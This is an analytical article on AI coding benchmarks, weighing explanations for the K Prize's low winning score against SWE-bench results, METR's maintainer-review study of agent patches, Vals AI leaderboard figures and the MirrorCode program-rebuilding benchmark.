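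ITC.ua also called the K Prize the first tournament in "vibe coding", a term the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had coined that February for describing a program to an AI and letting it write the code. A person who codes this way can look at the result and ask for changes, but the K Prize entries worked alone.

All three outlets contrasted the new issues with SWE-bench's public ones, so a reader could easily conclude that this difference explained the whole gap in scores.

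### What each explanation needs

The K Prize would show that coding agents were much weaker than advertised only if the leading agents also did badly on the same 120 issues, and nobody seems to have published that test. The closest comparison is DeepSeek-V3's score of about 21 percent on SWE-rebench's new issues, nearly three times the K Prize's winning score. However, the two sets of issues were different, and DeepSeek-V3 was not the best coding model of the time.

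Another explanation for the low score is that small models did badly under tight limits. If so, the winner's model should also do badly on old, public issues, and it did, scoring between 5 and 7 percent on SWE-bench Verified without extra training. Stronger models with more time should also do much better on new issues, which DeepSeek-V3's score of 21 percent supports.

The third possibility is that public benchmarks could not be trusted. The K Prize could show this by itself only if the same system scored far higher on public issues than on new ones. The contamination studies found such drops, but they were much smaller than tenfold, and the winning entry has no published score on Verified for comparison.

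All three can be partly true. Agents can be less useful than their scores suggest, even if the K Prize is poor evidence of this. Researchers have since tested more directly whether they are.

### Would a project accept the patches?

A project might still reject a patch that passes every test, because the patch is badly written or breaks something the tests don't cover. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of how often this happens. Four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by AI agents as if they were real submissions. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each patch. The patches covered 95 of the 500 Verified tasks and came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed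 SWE-bench's tests.

Maintainers can be strict, so METR also gave them 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already merged into their official code. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If the maintainers would merge a model's patches on 34 percent of the tasks, its adjusted score is 50 percent.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points lower than the automatic ones. The five models passed the tests on about 56 percent of the tasks, so their score by the maintainers' standard was about 32 percent. According to METR, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

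Some of the rejected patches were merely verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke unrelated code or failed to fix the bug. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

The comparison between agents and people is uneven. Each agent got a single attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments from the maintainers and tries again. METR therefore does not claim that agents are incapable of passing review, and thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the human patches, which would make the human baseline too high. But METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents, since real projects often require tests with a fix.

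METR also had the maintainers look at 31 patches that had failed the automatic tests, covering 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of those issues. The sample is small, but it suggests that faulty tests were not rejecting much good work by the agents.

The gap between the two kinds of score may have been growing, by 9.6 points a year on METR's estimate, but this is much less certain. When METR counted only the models that were the best available at their release, the estimate fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, so the true growth could easily be zero.

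So the agents of 2025 were less useful than a naive reader of their scores would expect. In early 2025, when the best models could solve 40 to 52 percent of Verified tasks, METR had also found that open-source developers worked more slowly with AI than without it. METR thinks the merge results make that finding slightly less surprising.

But this doesn't explain the low K Prize score. The contest used SWE-bench's testing method, so its 7.5 percent and SWE-bench's 75 percent are both based on patches that passed tests. If maintainers had reviewed the winner's nine fixes, they might well have rejected some of those too.

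### From 75 to 97 percent

Scores on SWE-bench Verified kept rising after the K Prize result. The testing company Vals AI runs every model with the same agent, whose only tool is a command line, and some models score lower this way than in their makers' own tests. GPT-5, for example, scored 69.0 percent in Vals AI's test, while OpenAI had reported 74.9 percent. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0 percent on Vals AI's leaderboard, and six other models had reached at least 95 percent. Vals AI no longer runs new models on the test because the top scores are already so close to 100 percent.

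A score of 97 percent is a little suspicious because OpenAI had found leaked answers and dozens of seriously flawed tests in the task set. The score is not a reliable estimate of the share of real bugs that an AI can fix. Still, the contamination studies give no reason to think that most of the rise came from memorization.

The smaller models on the leaderboard are more relevant to the K Prize. Qwen 3.6 27B scored 70.0 percent and Qwen 3.8 27B scored 86.0. Both are open models from the same Alibaba family as the model the K Prize winner reportedly used, and they are slightly smaller, so they should fit on the same chips. Newer models may have benefited from having more of the public answers in their training data, but the improvement is so large that much of it is probably real. Small models were weak in early 2025 mostly because developers hadn't yet worked out how to train them well for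 this kind of work.

Speed would still have been a problem. Qwen 3.8 27B averaged 10 minutes per task in Vals AI's tests and Qwen 3.6 27B averaged 17, while K Prize entries reportedly had about five minutes on slow hardware. Qwen 3.8 27B also processed about 2 million tokens per task, most of them presumably input.

Command A, an open-weight model with 111 billion parameters, is last on the leaderboard at 7.8 percent. The Canadian company Cohere released it in March 2025, the month K Prize entries closed. It got almost the same score as the K Prize winner, even though it is more than three times the size of the winner's model and was tested on old issues with public answers and without the contest's limits.

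### Rebuilding whole programs

Fixing bugs is a narrow test of programming. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a much longer test that June, *MirrorCode*, which Epoch AI developed with METR. A model has to rebuild an existing program from scratch. It can run the original and read the documentation, but it can't see the source code or go online. Its version must produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of test cases. Epoch AI hides about a third of these so that a model can't just store the right answers in a table, and counts a task as solved only if every test passes.

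In the most striking result, Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251 to rebuild gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI roughly estimates that an engineer working without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. Under its own strict rule, Epoch AI still counts the task as unsolved, because the best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only on a rare case in a command for editing dates.

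Opus 4.7 led the first results with 56 percent, and every model failed the most complex tasks, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. A single attempt at one of the largest tasks cost $2,600, and the AI worked on it for 19 days without human help.

These models date from 2026, so their results can't show what agents could do when the K Prize closed. But Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes an estimate from the MirrorCode developers that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30 percent, and only on simpler programs such as a calendar utility. A year earlier was roughly the summer of the K Prize result. An agent that could write a small working program by itself could probably have fixed more than 7.5 percent of ordinary GitHub issues if it had enough time.

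The inference is not conclusive, because the two tasks are quite different. In MirrorCode, the original program fully specifies what the new one should do, while a GitHub issue may be vague and the fix has to fit into a large codebase written by others. Nobody reviews the quality of the rebuilt programs, so METR's concern about patches that pass tests but aren't fit to merge applies here too.

Contamination could also have helped the models, since the original programs are open source and their code was probably in the training data. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorization. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, so memorization doesn't seem to be the main reason for the results, although Epoch AI can't rule out that it contributes.

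### Was there a second round?

Another K Prize round could have shown how much the open models had improved on unseen issues. When the first round closed in March 2025, Konwinski wrote that his team was already using what it had learned to work on the next phase, and that he still intended to pay the $1 million.

It is unclear whether that round took place. No announcement of it or scores from it have been found. Konwinski's blog lists posts up to July 2026, but none about the K Prize after March 2025. This is only weak evidence that the round didn't happen, because the blog has no post about the first winner either, and he announced that result on X. The contest belongs to the Laude Institute, a nonprofit that Konwinski founded, and the few updates featured on its website don't mention a second round. Its undated terms of use still refer to the K Prize rules.

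Laude Institute's *Slingshots // ONE* introduces a batch of research projects that the institute supports. It lists Konwinski and Alex Shaw, who had helped build the K Prize, among the people behind a benchmark for AI agents that work through a command line.

There is no report of anyone winning the $1 million since the first round, and whether an entrant could still claim it is unknown.
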